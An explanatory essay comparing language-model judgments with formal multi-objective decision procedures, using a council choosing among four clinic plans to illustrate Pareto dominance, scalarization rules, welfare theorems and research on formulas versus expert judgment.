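# Do Language Models Make Worse Multi-Objective Tradeoffs than Explicit Scalarization Procedures?

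## What would make one tradeoff worse than another?

A multi-objective decision is a choice in which several goals matter and no option is best for all of them, as when a family weighs the rent of a flat against the journey to work. Economists and operations researchers have built formal procedures for such choices. An analyst scores every option on every goal, removes the options that break a limit, and combines each remaining option's scores into one number. A person can instead describe the options to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and ask for the best one. Whether asking a model gives worse decisions than calculating depends on what counts as a bad decision, and some bad tradeoffs are much easier to prove than others.

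### Four clinic plans and a budget

Suppose a council that serves two districts, North and South, must choose one of four plans for new clinics. It can spend 8 million, and its planners have rated what each plan would do for each district on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Plan | Benefit to North | Benefit to South | Cost (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 9 |
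| D | 4 | 4 | 5 |

An objective is something the decision-maker wants to increase or reduce. The council's two objectives are the benefit to North and the benefit to South. The affected parties are the people whose interests the choice helps or harms, in this case the residents of the districts. A constraint is a limit that an acceptable option must respect, such as the budget. An option is feasible if it respects every constraint. A, B and D are feasible, but C is a million over budget.

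One option Pareto-dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B dominates D because it does more for both districts. An option is Pareto-optimal when no available option dominates it. Among the three affordable plans, A and B are Pareto-optimal.

D is cheaper than B, though, which could be a reason to choose it. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) works through an invented example of a crisis-response centre in which two of six options look dominated. It warns that dropping them would be premature because cost is not among the criteria. Dropping D would also be premature if the council could spend the 2 million it saves on something else. So we need to stipulate that the money is a grant for clinics and that the council must return whatever it does not use. Cost is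 then only a constraint, and D has no advantage over B.

The order of the checks matters too. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (Siraj and Barbati, 2026) sets out a procedure for choosing a language model to run an AI agent, and the same steps fit the council's choice. The procedure removes infeasible options first, then dominated ones, and uses weights only if more than one option is left. If the price of B rose to 9 million, B would become unaffordable, and D would be Pareto-optimal again, since no affordable plan would beat it for both districts.

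To choose between A and B, the council needs a way to compare one district's gain with the other's loss. Scalarization does this by using a stated rule to turn an option's objective values into one number. *ParetoChat* (2026), which presents a conversational tool for such problems, expresses this rule as a function from a list of *m* objective values to a single real number. The simplest scalarization is the weighted sum, which multiplies each objective by its weight and adds the results. *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* (2026), a study of how to place real clinics, describes the weighted form as widely used and notes that somebody has to specify its weights beforehand.

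### Five ways to choose badly

Choosing D is the clearest mistake. B beats it by one point in each district, so B is also one point ahead on every weighted average of the two. Siraj and Barbati note more generally that a dominance check depends only on how the options rank on each measure, so changing the units or weights cannot alter its result.

Choosing C is a different kind of error. C does more for South than any other plan, so a council that cared mostly about South might want it, but could not afford it however large the benefit.

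The council might also instruct the chooser to pick the affordable plan that leaves the worse-off district with the most. A leaves South with 2, D leaves both districts with 4, and B leaves both with 5, so B is the correct choice. A chooser who returns A has broken the rule, whether or not the rule was wise. Without the instruction, A would have been a reasonable choice.

If the clerk relists the plans as B, A, D, C and the answer changes from A to B, though nothing about the clinics has changed, the chooser shows an order effect. Detecting one takes at least two trials and doesn't show which answer was better, and a chooser who picks D every time shows no order effect. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman count invariance, the principle that a preference should not depend on how the options are presented, among the four substantive assumptions of expected utility theory, the standard account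 of rational choice under risk. Dominance is another. They also concluded that no single theory could both uphold these rules and describe how people really choose, so a model that breaks them is making a mistake that people make too.

The last failure is choosing an option that the people affected would not accept if they knew the facts. Suppose North already has a hospital and South has no doctor, but the planners' scores missed this. Residents of both districts might reject plan A once they learned this. Yet plan A is affordable, plan B does not dominate it, and a chooser could pick it every time, regardless of the order in which the plans were presented.

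A short program could check for the other four failures by comparing the choice with something already fixed: the benefit scores, the budget, the council's instruction, or the chooser's own answer to the same question. Two council members with opposite politics would get the same results. But finding out what informed residents would accept requires informing them and asking, and residents of North and South may well give different answers.

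### Why A against B has no correct answer

A gives North four points more than B and South three points fewer. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much each district should count, and the scores cannot settle it. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, apply a precise test to situations of this kind. Take the difference between two options on each objective, which for A minus B is (4, −3). Apply every weighting that the decision-maker allows, and note the smallest and the largest total. The stated goals support a winner only if both totals fall on the same side of zero. With a weight *w* for North and 1 − *w* for South, the total is

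4*w* − 3(1 − *w*) = 7*w* − 3,

which runs from −3 to 4 as *w* goes from 0 to 1. Neither plan has the support of the stated goals. For B against D the total is 1 at every weighting, and B wins.

Partial agreement on the weights can be enough. If the council agrees only that North should count for at least as much as South, then *w* is at least 0.5, the total never falls below 0.5, and A wins. But this still assumes that adding is the right way to combine the districts, and someone has to choose the form of the formula as well as its weights. Pan and colleagues note that vetoes and strict priorities need separate rules. The instruction to help the worse-off district most is not a weighted sum either, and it selects B, whereas equal weights select A by 5.5 to 5.

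A language model may still name a winner when the criteria conflict. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, 200 pairs of answers to simple tasks and showed it every pair in both orders. Each answer was better than the other on some criteria and worse on others. When explicitly told to withhold a verdict whenever the criteria conflicted, the model never named a winner in 400 trials. When the instructions left this open, it named a winner in 176 trials, and in 119 of those it did not mention the extra assumption its verdict needed. Pan and colleagues call this silent value completion.

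The council has to build something, so it is reasonable for an answer to name a winner, but the answer should also state the assumption behind the choice. If "A" was chosen by a weighted sum, a council member who reads only "A" cannot tell that it wins only when North's weight is more than three sevenths of the total.

A model can get the checkable parts right and still do this. Pan and colleagues also tested six smaller models without step-by-step reasoning. All six got every one of the 2,566 dominance cases right, but they also named winners in some of the 1,345 conflicts, which the instructions forbade. The rate ranged from 9% to 81% across models. Three models with reasoning switched on broke the same rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. Reasoning therefore makes models much better at following a rule, but it does not let them recover weights that nobody has stated.

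### Where a formula gets its answer

A weighted sum will almost always rank A against B, because someone has chosen the weights. According to the Government Analysis Function, the output indicates what to choose if the decision-maker sticks to their earlier stated preferences, and it rarely captures every nuance of a decision.

Oregon's attempt to rank medical treatments shows how much a formula can leave out. In 1989 the state legislature created a commission to rank treatments for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, so that the state could fund the list from the top down until the money ran out. The commission first used a formula that set cost against health gain. It ranked treatments for thumb-sucking and acute headaches well above treatment for cystic fibrosis, according to The American Prospect's *unhealthy rations* (1991). *A Brief History of Health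 Services Prioritization in Oregon*, by DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the programme, explains that cheap and very effective treatments for minor complaints outranked moderately expensive, moderately effective ones for grave illness. Every commissioner, physician or not, disagreed with the result. DiPrete and Coffman concluded that the formula could measure the cost of remedying a condition but not how important it is to treat the condition at all.

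The commission abandoned the formula and ranked broad categories of care, based largely on what the public had said in hearings, focus groups and a survey. Federal lawyers objected that the public's answers might be biased against people with disabilities, and the commission had to remove the survey. Asking affected people is the right test for the fifth kind of failure, but it matters whom one asks and what they know.

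A later Oregon formula, in use from 2008, gives each category of care a published weight, from 100 for maternity and newborn care to 1 for care of little consequence. Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013) reports that commissioners had to move fewer than 5% of items by hand, compared with more than 70% under the previous method. The formula's ranking matched the commissioners' judgment much more closely, but they had also set the weights. Federal officials have since told the state to phase out the legal waiver behind the list by 1 January 2027, according to Oregon Health Authority's *Benefit Update*.

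Matching a formula is not the same as making a good decision, so when an experiment scores a language model against a weighted sum, the meaning of a mismatch depends on who chose the weights and whether the model was given them. If the council chose the weights and the model was given them, a mismatch is a departure from a stated rule. A mismatch with weights that an experimenter chose and left out of the model's instructions shows only that the model's choice reflects different priorities from the experimenter's.

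The scores are as open to doubt as the weights. Pan and colleagues applied one fixed rule to people's ratings of chatbot answers on three criteria. The rule contradicted a person's overall verdict in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when it used that person's own ratings, and in 28.8% when it used the average ratings of three other people. A planner's score of 2 for South may likewise hide disagreement between residents who would give it 0 and others who would give it 5.

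### Three ways to involve a model

In direct judgment, a model reads the options and names one without anyone calculating an explicit score. For example, the council pastes in its four plans and the model answers "B".

In a model-set formula, the model supplies the criteria, weights or scores, and a program combines them. For example, the model might propose 0.4 for North and 0.6 for South, and a spreadsheet would do the calculation. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (2026) describes two such designs. One asks several copies of a model to act as experts, discards outlying answers and adjusts the remaining weights until they agree. The other has models rate the options and takes the weights from the analytic hierarchy process, which derives them from pairwise comparisons of importance.

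A model can also write and run code. It translates the council's description, including the budget, into a program. A solver, which is software that searches for the mathematically best option, then returns the plan.

We can infer little about one arrangement from results for another, because each fails in a different place. In *OPT-Engine*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had models solve the same optimization problems in words and in code. On the hardest route-planning problems, DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from late 2025, was right 2% of the time in words and 80% with a solver. Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model, did better in words than in code on easy problems, because most of its code would not run. Which method does better therefore depends on the model and the size of the problem.

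A typical failure in code is a missing constraint. If a program for the clinics omits the budget and puts 0.6 of the weight on South, it will select C, the plan the council cannot afford. The solver will still report an "optimal" status, which means only that it solved the problem as coded. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026) found a mild version of this. Claude Opus 4.6 obtained the "optimal" status more often than GPT-5.5 (478 times against 470) but had fewer correct answers (442 against 447).

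When a language model sets the numbers in a formula, they can be faulty even if the arithmetic is correct. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked for the most that person would pay for each of two flights, flats or hotel rooms. They also asked what price change would make the person indifferent between the two offers. The two sets of answers should agree, but no model gave answers that could all be explained by one set of dollar values. In 2% to 13% of comparisons, depending on the model, the two ways of asking clearly favoured opposite offers. Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, and people are also known to be inconsistent about prices, so the result does not show that models are less consistent than the humans they stand in for.

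Order effects do not fully carry over to scalarization either. Reordering the plans can change a model's direct answer. A correct program selects the same plan in any order, unless two plans tie, and the order cannot affect weights that a model proposes before it has seen the plans.

A model's stated weights may not predict its direct choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a closely related question by estimating models' preferences from questionnaire-style tasks and then from their moves in strategic games. Every model put a high weight on the environment in the questionnaires and a substantially lower one in the games. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) likewise found that preferences inferred from models' choices describe their behavior better than their stated preferences do. A council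 that likes the weights a model proposes therefore still knows little about which clinic the model would pick if asked directly.

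## How do formal procedures choose?

Most formal procedures begin with Pareto dominance, the one comparison that needs no weights. An analyst compares the options in pairs and removes any option that another one dominates. Among the clinic plans, this step removes only D, and the budget then rules out C.

Screening rarely leaves a single option. If an option is the outright best on one objective, nothing can dominate it, however badly it does on the others, so when there are many objectives, many poor options survive. To choose among the remaining options, the analyst needs a rule for trading one objective against another, and the common rules rank these plans differently.

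### Why no weights select B

With a weight of *w* for North and 1 − *w* for South, and leaving the budget aside for the moment, the weighted sums of the three undominated plans are

A: 2 + 7*w*; B: 5; C: 9 − 7*w*.

At equal weights, A and C both score 5.5. Raising *w* increases A's score and lowering it increases C's, so one of the two always scores at least 5.5. B scores 5 at every weight, so it is never chosen, even though no other plan dominates it.

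*The Power of the Weighted Sum Scalarization for Approximating Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2019) calls a solution supported if some set of positive weights makes it optimal. B is unsupported. On a graph with North's benefit on the horizontal axis and South's on the vertical axis, B lies just below the straight line from A to C, because the two benefits add up to 11 at every point on that line but only 10 at B. Choosing by weighted sum is like moving a straight line outwards across the graph and taking the last plan it touches, which is always A or C.

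A weighted sum can miss many of the available compromises. Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, computed the winner for 99 weights on a curve of 10,001 compromises between two criteria. The curve bent the same way as the clinic plans do, so every weighted-sum winner was at an end of the curve and never at the balanced compromise in between. An engineer who explored the options by varying the weights would not have found those in the middle.

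Whether the council should mind depends on what the planners' scores mean. If a point of benefit is worth the same wherever it falls, B is worse than A, by 10 points to 11. But if the first few points matter more to a district than the last few, the raw scores shouldn't be added directly. Taking square roots first gives 3 + 1.41 = 4.41 for A, the same for C, and 2.24 + 2.24 = 4.47 for B, so B wins.

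Support also depends on what else is on the list. Once the budget removes C, B wins whenever *w* is below 3/7.

### Rules that can select B

The Chebyshev rule measures how far each plan falls short of an ideal point, which combines the best available score on each objective. With all four plans on the table the ideal is (9, 9), and no plan reaches it. The rule weights each district's shortfall, keeps the larger of the two, and selects the plan for which that figure is smallest:

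minimize max{ *w*<sub>N</sub>(9 − North), *w*<sub>S</sub>(9 − South) }.

With both weights set to 1, the worst shortfall is 7 for A, 7 for C, 5 for D and 4 for B, so B wins.

This method has a small flaw. A plan worth 5 to North and 7 to South would dominate B, but the two would tie because each has a worst shortfall of 4. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) gives the usual fix, which comes from Andrzej Wierzbicki's achievement scalarizing function. The fix adds a small multiple of the total shortfall to the worst shortfall, so that ties go to the better plan.

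Wierzbicki's function also lets the decision-maker replace the ideal point with levels they would be content with. According to *ParetoChat*, people can often name such levels more naturally than exact weights. If the council would be content with 4 points in each district, B exceeds both levels by 1 and A falls 2 short in South, so B wins. If the council chooses 8 in North and 2 in South, A meets both levels and B falls 3 short in North, so A wins. The weights are the same in both cases, and the council expresses its preference through the levels instead.

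Another approach, the epsilon-constraint method, optimizes one objective and turns the others into limits. For example, the council might ask for the affordable plan that does most for North, provided that South gets at least 4. A fails this limit, and B does more for North than D, so the council would choose B. Any Pareto-optimal option can be the best one under suitable limits, so the method can select unsupported options too.

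Setting a floor still involves a tradeoff between the districts. With a floor of 2 for South, plan A wins. Raising the floor to 2.5 makes B the winner and lowers North's score by four points. No affordable plan meets a floor of 6. A council that argues only about what sounds like a decent minimum may decide how much North gives up for South without discussing it.

A floor on one objective is useful when that objective is easy to measure and another is not. *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* sets a floor on the share of the population that the upgraded clinics cover. The final plan must keep at least 1 − *e*<sup>−*αβ*</sup> of the best achievable coverage, where planners set *α* and *β* between 0 and 1. Even at the strictest setting (*α* = *β* = 1), this guarantees only about 63% of the best coverage. Experts' written advice guides the choice among plans that meet the floor.

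A strict priority ordering, also called lexicographic, compares options on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. If North comes first, A wins. If South comes first, C wins before the budget is applied and B wins after. The rule allows no compensation between objectives, so with South first, a plan that gave South 5.1 and North nothing would beat B. *ParetoChat* shows the effect in a real problem, assigning 349 delivery orders to couriers. With equal weights, the plan had 166 minutes of total delivery delay and 340 minutes of travel to pick-up points. Putting delivery delay strictly first cut the delay to 144 minutes but raised the travel to 381.

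Maximin selects the option whose lowest score is highest. It formalizes the instruction to help the worse-off district most, and it picks B. The equal-weight Chebyshev rule with ideal point (9, 9) is equivalent, because the plan with the smallest worst shortfall from 9 also has the highest minimum score. Under maximin, a gain to the better-off district can't make up for even a small drop in the lowest score, so the rule would select B over a plan that gave North 9 and South 4.9.

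The Nash product multiplies the scores instead of adding them. John Nash derived it for bargaining between two parties. A's product is 9 × 2 = 18, C's is also 18, D's is 16, and B wins with 25. *Scalarizing Functions in Bayesian Multiobjective Optimization* (2019) includes a weighted version among the rules that can find options a weighted sum misses. Multiplying the scores ranks plans in the same order as adding their logarithms, so raising one district from 2 to 4 counts as much as raising the other from 4 to 8. The rule therefore favours balance, but less strictly than maximin does: the plan worth 9 and 4.9 has a product of 44.1 and would beat B. If either district gets nothing, the product is zero.

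### What the units do

Suppose the planners had rated South's benefit from 0 to 20 and North's from 0 to 10. The clinics would be the same, but A would score (9, 4) and B would score (5, 10). With equal weights and the budget in force, B would win by 7.5 to 6.5, whereas A won by 5.5 to 5 on the original scales.

Doubling South's scale has the same effect as giving South twice North's weight, so North's share falls to a third, below the 3/7 that A needs. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning until someone fixes the units. Frommann notes that people in engineering expect weights to express their preferences, although a weight's effect depends strongly on how they have scaled the criteria.

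Maximin has the same weakness in a milder form. It still selects B when South's scale doubles, because B's lowest score is 5 and A's is 4. If the scale triples, the scores become (9, 6) for A and (5, 15) for B, so maximin selects A.

Stretching one district's scale doesn't change which plan has the highest Nash product, because it multiplies every plan's product by the same number. But the scale needs a meaningful zero, because moving the zero can change the choice. Plan B wins with a product of 5 × 5 = 25 against 9 × 2 = 18 for A, but if every South score rises by 10 points, A wins with 9 × 12 = 108 against 5 × 15 = 75. In bargaining, zero is what each side gets if the talks fail. For the clinics, it might be the care each district would have if the council built nothing, though somebody would have to decide that this was the right baseline.

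### Weights from comparisons, and scales from the list

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed, avoids asking for weights outright. As Saaty (2013), in *On the Measurement of Intangibles*, describes it, people compare criteria in pairs and say how many times more important one is than the other, on a scale from 1 to 9. Imagine that the council also cared about how soon a plan could open, and gave these answers:

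| | North | South | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| South | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Speed | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

Each entry compares the row with the column, so North counts twice as much as South. The lower half contains the reciprocals of the upper half. The weights are the matrix's principal eigenvector, the positive numbers adding up to 1 whose proportions stay the same when the matrix multiplies them. With three criteria, a shortcut is to multiply the entries in each row, take the cube root of each product, and divide each root by the sum of the three. The roots are 2.29, 1 and 0.44, so the weights are 0.61, 0.27 and 0.12.

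These answers are slightly inconsistent. If North counts twice as much as South and South twice as much as speed, North should count four times as much as speed, but the council said six. In a perfectly consistent matrix of *n* criteria, the stretching factor *λ* equals *n*. Here *n* is 3 and *λ* is 3.018, so the consistency index, (*λ* − *n*)/(*n* − 1), is 0.009. Dividing that by the average index of matrices filled in at random, about 0.52 for three criteria, gives a consistency ratio of 0.02. Analysts commonly accept ratios up to 0.1.

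If the 6 is changed to 1/2, the council ranks North above South, South above speed, and speed above North. The calculation still returns reasonable-looking weights of a third for each criterion. Only the ratio, which jumps to 0.48, shows that the council's rankings are circular. A low ratio shows only that the answers agree with one another, so a council that forgot South has no doctor could still have a ratio of zero.

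The number of comparisons grows quickly. In Saaty's example, a family choosing among three houses on eight criteria first makes 28 comparisons between pairs of criteria, then compares the houses in pairs on each criterion. In what Saaty calls the distributive mode, the houses' scores on each criterion add up to 1. In the ideal mode, the best house on a criterion gets 1 and the others get a fraction of that.

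TOPSIS ("technique for order of preference by similarity to ideal solution") is another standard ranking method. It divides each column of scores by the square root of the sum of its squares, then applies the weights. Next, it measures each option's straight-line distance *d*<sup>+</sup> to an ideal point made of the best score in each column, and its distance *d*<sup>−</sup> to an opposite point made of the worst scores. The option with the highest *d*<sup>−</sup>/(*d*<sup>+</sup> + *d*<sup>−</sup>) ranks first.

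AHP's shares and TOPSIS's rescaling both address the problem with units, since doubling every South score no longer changes anything. But the scale now depends on which options are on the list. The table shows what each rule selects with equal weights, first with C on the list and then without it. The AHP row assumes that the council's comparisons of the plans match the ratios of the planners' scores.

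| Rule | C on the list | C struck off |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of raw scores | A and C tie | A |
| Chebyshev, ideal point from the list | B | A |
| AHP, distributive mode | A and C tie | B |
| TOPSIS | A and C tie | B |
| Maximin | B | B |
| Nash product | B | B |

The council can't afford C, so removing C from the list shouldn't affect the choice between A and B. Yet it reverses the ranking of A and B under three of the six rules. The Chebyshev rule switches from B to A, because removing C moves the ideal point from (9, 9) to (9, 5). A's shortfall in South shrinks from 7 to 3, while B's shortfall in North stays at 4. AHP and TOPSIS switch from A to B. C has the highest South score, so after removing it, rescaling raises the remaining South scores and widens B's lead there. Under AHP, B's score rises from 0.25 to 0.37 and A's from 0.275 to 0.34. Under TOPSIS, B's score rises from 0.43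 to 0.56 and A's stays at 0.50.

Applying the budget first, as Siraj and Barbati recommend, keeps unaffordable plans from changing the choice between the others, but affordable plans can still change it. If the price of C fell to 8 million, C would join the list, the Chebyshev ideal would return to (9, 9), and the council would switch from A to B because of a plan it was not going to build. It is safer to fix the ends of the scale and the ideal point before looking at the options. Saaty offers the ideal mode for people who want to preserve their ranking when new houses are added, but says that preserving it is not always desirable. A buyer may well learn something about the market from a house they don't buy, but it is harder to see what the council would learn about A and B from C.

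### Asking people for weights

"How important is each objective?" is a poor question for setting weights, though an obvious one, because it leaves out how much of each objective is at stake. Suppose every councillor says that North and South are equally important. Treating that answer as equal weights on the planners' scores selects A.

Many analysts instead ask people to compare swings, that is, whether they would rather move North or South from its worst score to its best. Among the affordable plans, North runs from 4 to 9 and South from 2 to 5. If the councillors call these two swings equally important, then 5*w* = 3(1 − *w*), which gives *w* = 0.375, and B wins by 5 to 4.6. The winner has changed even though the councillors still say "equally important". If the analyst had already struck out D, North's range would have been 5 to 9. The two swings would then have matched the differences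 between A and B, so judging them equally important would have produced a tie.

The way an analyst lists the objectives can also change the result, even unintentionally. If South's benefit appears under two headings, such as maternity care and child health, and each heading gets the same weight as North's single one, South has two thirds of the weight and B wins.

Health economists often value outcomes by asking about exchanges. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) describes two of their methods. In a person trade-off, if bringing four people to a modest outcome is as good as bringing one person to an excellent one, the modest outcome is worth a quarter as much. This assumes that benefits add up across people, so a council cannot use the results to decide whether it should add them. In a time trade-off, if four years in some state are as good as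 one excellent year, a year in that state is worth a quarter as much. This assumes that years add up within a life, which rules out each extra year mattering a little less.

Some people have no settled weights to report. *ParetoChat* notes that decision-makers' preferences may be incomplete and may change as they learn which exchanges are possible. In Ethiopia, experts gave advice in ordinary language, and it could change during planning. Siraj and Barbati mention trade-off methods for people who can give only partial information. The council may need to give very little. To choose between A and B under a weighted sum, it only has to know whether North's weight is above 3/7, which it can settle by saying whether it would take three points from South to give North four. But that is the same as choosing between A and B, so eliciting weights saves the council no thought when there are only two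 plans. It becomes useful when there are twenty plans, or when the council has to use the same weights again next year.

### When each objective is somebody's welfare

The clinic scores belong to two groups of people, which has made little difference so far. A single decision-maker's weights reflect taste, but weights between districts set how much each district's benefit counts. Two theorems bear on whether any formula can justify those weights.

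Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argued for adding. The theorem concerns gambles as well as certain outcomes. It assumes that each person, and also the moral observer who judges on everyone's behalf, ranks gambles as expected utility theory requires. That means each of them can give every outcome a number, called its von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, and rank gambles by the average. The only ethical premise is that if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the observer. The conclusion, as Mongin (1994) states it, is that the observer's utility must have the form

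*u* = Σ *a<sub>i</sub>u<sub>i</sub>* + *b*,

a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities plus a constant.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a version of the proof that applies to the clinics. It compares two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives both districts a clinic and tails gives neither. In the second, heads gives North a clinic and tails gives South one. Each district has an even chance of a clinic under either toss, so both are indifferent, and the council must be too. If building nothing has a value of zero, the value of building both clinics must therefore equal the value of North's clinic alone plus the value of South's alone. When only North is affected, the council has to rank outcomes as North does, so North's part of the sum is North's own utility times some weight, and the same goes for South.

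People who dislike the conclusion usually focus on the two coin tosses. The second toss always leaves one district without a clinic while its neighbour has one, which never happens with the first. A council that cares about equality in actual outcomes might therefore prefer the first. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several philosophers who accept the ethical premise when outcomes are certain but not for gambles.

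Suppose C were affordable and the planners' scores were von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. A coin toss between A and C would then give each district an average of 5.5, and both would prefer it to B. A council that meets Harsanyi's conditions therefore cannot rank B above both A and C. A council that follows maximin or the Nash product does rank B above both, and would reject the coin toss even though both districts prefer it.

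But the scores may not be utilities of that kind, which is the basis of the economist Amartya Sen's objection that Harsanyi's theorems are hardly relevant to social ethics (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015). Utility in Harsanyi's sense comes from choices between gambles, and it need not rise in proportion to how well off someone is. If the districts dislike risk so much that their utility is the square root of the planners' score, both prefer B to the coin toss (2.24 against an average of 2.21), and the unweighted sum of utilities selects B. This is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that it is no longer utilitarianism, which adds up welfare itself. So even someone who accepts every premise of the theorem knows only that the council should add something up, not which weights or measure of benefit to use.

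Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, written a few years before Harsanyi's work, starts from less information and reaches a bleaker result. It uses only people's rankings of the options, not how much they prefer one to another. The paper opens with an old puzzle about majority voting. If one voter ranks three options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so majority voting gives the group no ranking.

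Arrow asked whether any other method would do better, and set five conditions. The method must produce a ranking for every admissible set of individual rankings. If an option rises in people's rankings and nothing else changes, it must not lose to an option it used to beat. The choice among given options must depend only on how people rank those options. The method must not impose any social preference regardless of what people want. It also must not let one person always prevail. Arrow proved that with at least three options, which people are free to rank in any order, no method meets all five conditions.

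The third condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, has drawn the most dispute. Arrow defended it with an election in which a candidate dies after the vote. He argued that officials should be able to cross out the name and get the same winner from the survivors. A points system can fail this test. Suppose each voter ranks four candidates, who get 4, 3, 2 and 1 points from first place to last. Two voters rank them *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*, and a third ranks them *z*, *w*, *x*, *y*, so *x* wins with 10 points to 8 for *z*. If *y*, whom every voter ranks below *x*, is removed and the remaining places are worth 3, 2 and 1 points, *x* and *z* tie at 7. C caused the same kind of problem for TOPSIS and the Chebyshev rule.

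Like many others, Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, calls the condition an unfortunate one to impose on ethical judgments. Pearce blames it on an unreflective borrowing of methods from natural science. What people think of the unavailable options can be evidence of how strongly they feel about the available ones, and Arrow saw that the condition excluded this evidence. Arrow restates the theorem with the opening words "If we exclude the possibility of interpersonal comparisons of utility", and then maintains that no such comparison is meaningful. Sen showed in 1970 that even measuring how strongly each person feels does not remove the impossibility unless one person's gains or levels of welfare can be compared with another's.

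A weighted sum of the planners' scores escapes Arrow's result because it makes that comparison. It weighs the gap between 2 and 5 in South against the gap between 5 and 9 in North, so the formula is meaningful only if comparing those gaps is meaningful.

Harsanyi (2008), in the dictionary entry *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that people make such comparisons all the time. Someone with a spare concert ticket wonders which friend would enjoy it most. They may guess wrong, particularly about people from a very different background, but that does not make the judgment meaningless. Harsanyi also distinguishes two kinds of comparison that a council might confuse. Adding utilities requires comparing differences, such as whether South gains as much from three more points as North does. Maximin requires comparing levels to determine which district is worse off. Planners may be able to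 tell that South is worse off without knowing how much three points are worth there.

Proposals for doing the comparison properly also rest on assumptions. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends measuring happiness in the smallest increases a person can notice, a unit that goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reply that if each such increase counts the same for everyone, a more sensitive person gains more welfare from the same improvement in their circumstances. Relative utilitarianism, for which Karni and Weymark (2024) offer new axioms, rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 before adding them. For the affordable clinic plans, with the planners' scores standing in for utilities, B wins by 1.2 to A's 1. Adding C back to the list puts A ahead of B again, by 1 to 0.86.

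## Have formulas done better than human experts?

Psychologists have compared formulas with expert judgment for almost a century, usually by having both make predictions and checking them against what happened. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published the sociologist Ernest Burgess's study of 3,000 released prisoners. For each prisoner, Burgess counted how many of 21 facts, such as the crime and the number of earlier offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. They did slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. Grove and Meehl knew of no earlier comparison when they wrote *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996).

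The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such studies in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the facts in their head, while in statistical or mechanical prediction, a fixed procedure combines them. Meehl counted one study as a win for the experts, but a later correction turned it into a tie, so the formulas equalled or beat the experts in every study. In one of them, college counsellors predicted first-year grades after interviewing each student and reading a file of test results. An equation that used only an aptitude score and the student's school record predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

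### How large is the advantage?

Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies comparing formulas with experts, including doctors, parole boards and admissions committees, in a meta-analysis published in full in 2000. In Grove and Meehl's summary, the formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the two were about equally accurate in 64, and the experts were clearly more accurate in 8. A difference counted as clear if it was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct.

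Formulas often tied with experts but rarely lost. The ties also make the experts look better than they were, because experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less. The eight studies that experts won had no field or profession in common, and Grove and Meehl attributed those wins to chance and the extra information. Training and experience made little difference to how well experts did against the formula.

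*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. The table gives correlations between predictions and later results, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The middle column estimates the correlation for a formula with ideal weights, and the last column estimates it for a formula whose weights were fitted to one group of people and then applied to another.

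| Outcome | Experts | Formula, ideal weights | Formula, new group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Advancement at work | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| University grades | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Other academic results | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Formulas' lead over experts is large for job performance, but under the stricter estimate it disappears for advancement and for academic results other than grades. The training figures come from only 188 people. In one sample of 38 graduate students, faculty ratings predicted later achievement better than the formula did (0.74 versus 0.54).

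### A copy that beats the original

An expert might predict worse than a formula because they use the wrong weights or because they apply good weights inconsistently. Psychologists separated the two explanations by fitting a weighted sum to an expert's past judgments and using it in the expert's place. This copy contains no knowledge that the expert lacks, yet *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that it usually predicts better. In one study, 80 graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades from ten measures, and every one of them predicted less accurately than their own copy.

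The copy's advantage is that it applies the same weights every time. An interviewer may give past achievements a lot of weight for one candidate and little for the next. If the variation is random, we can calculate how much accuracy it costs. Let *v* be the variance of the random part divided by the variance of the consistent part. Then

expert's correlation = copy's correlation / √(1 + *v*).

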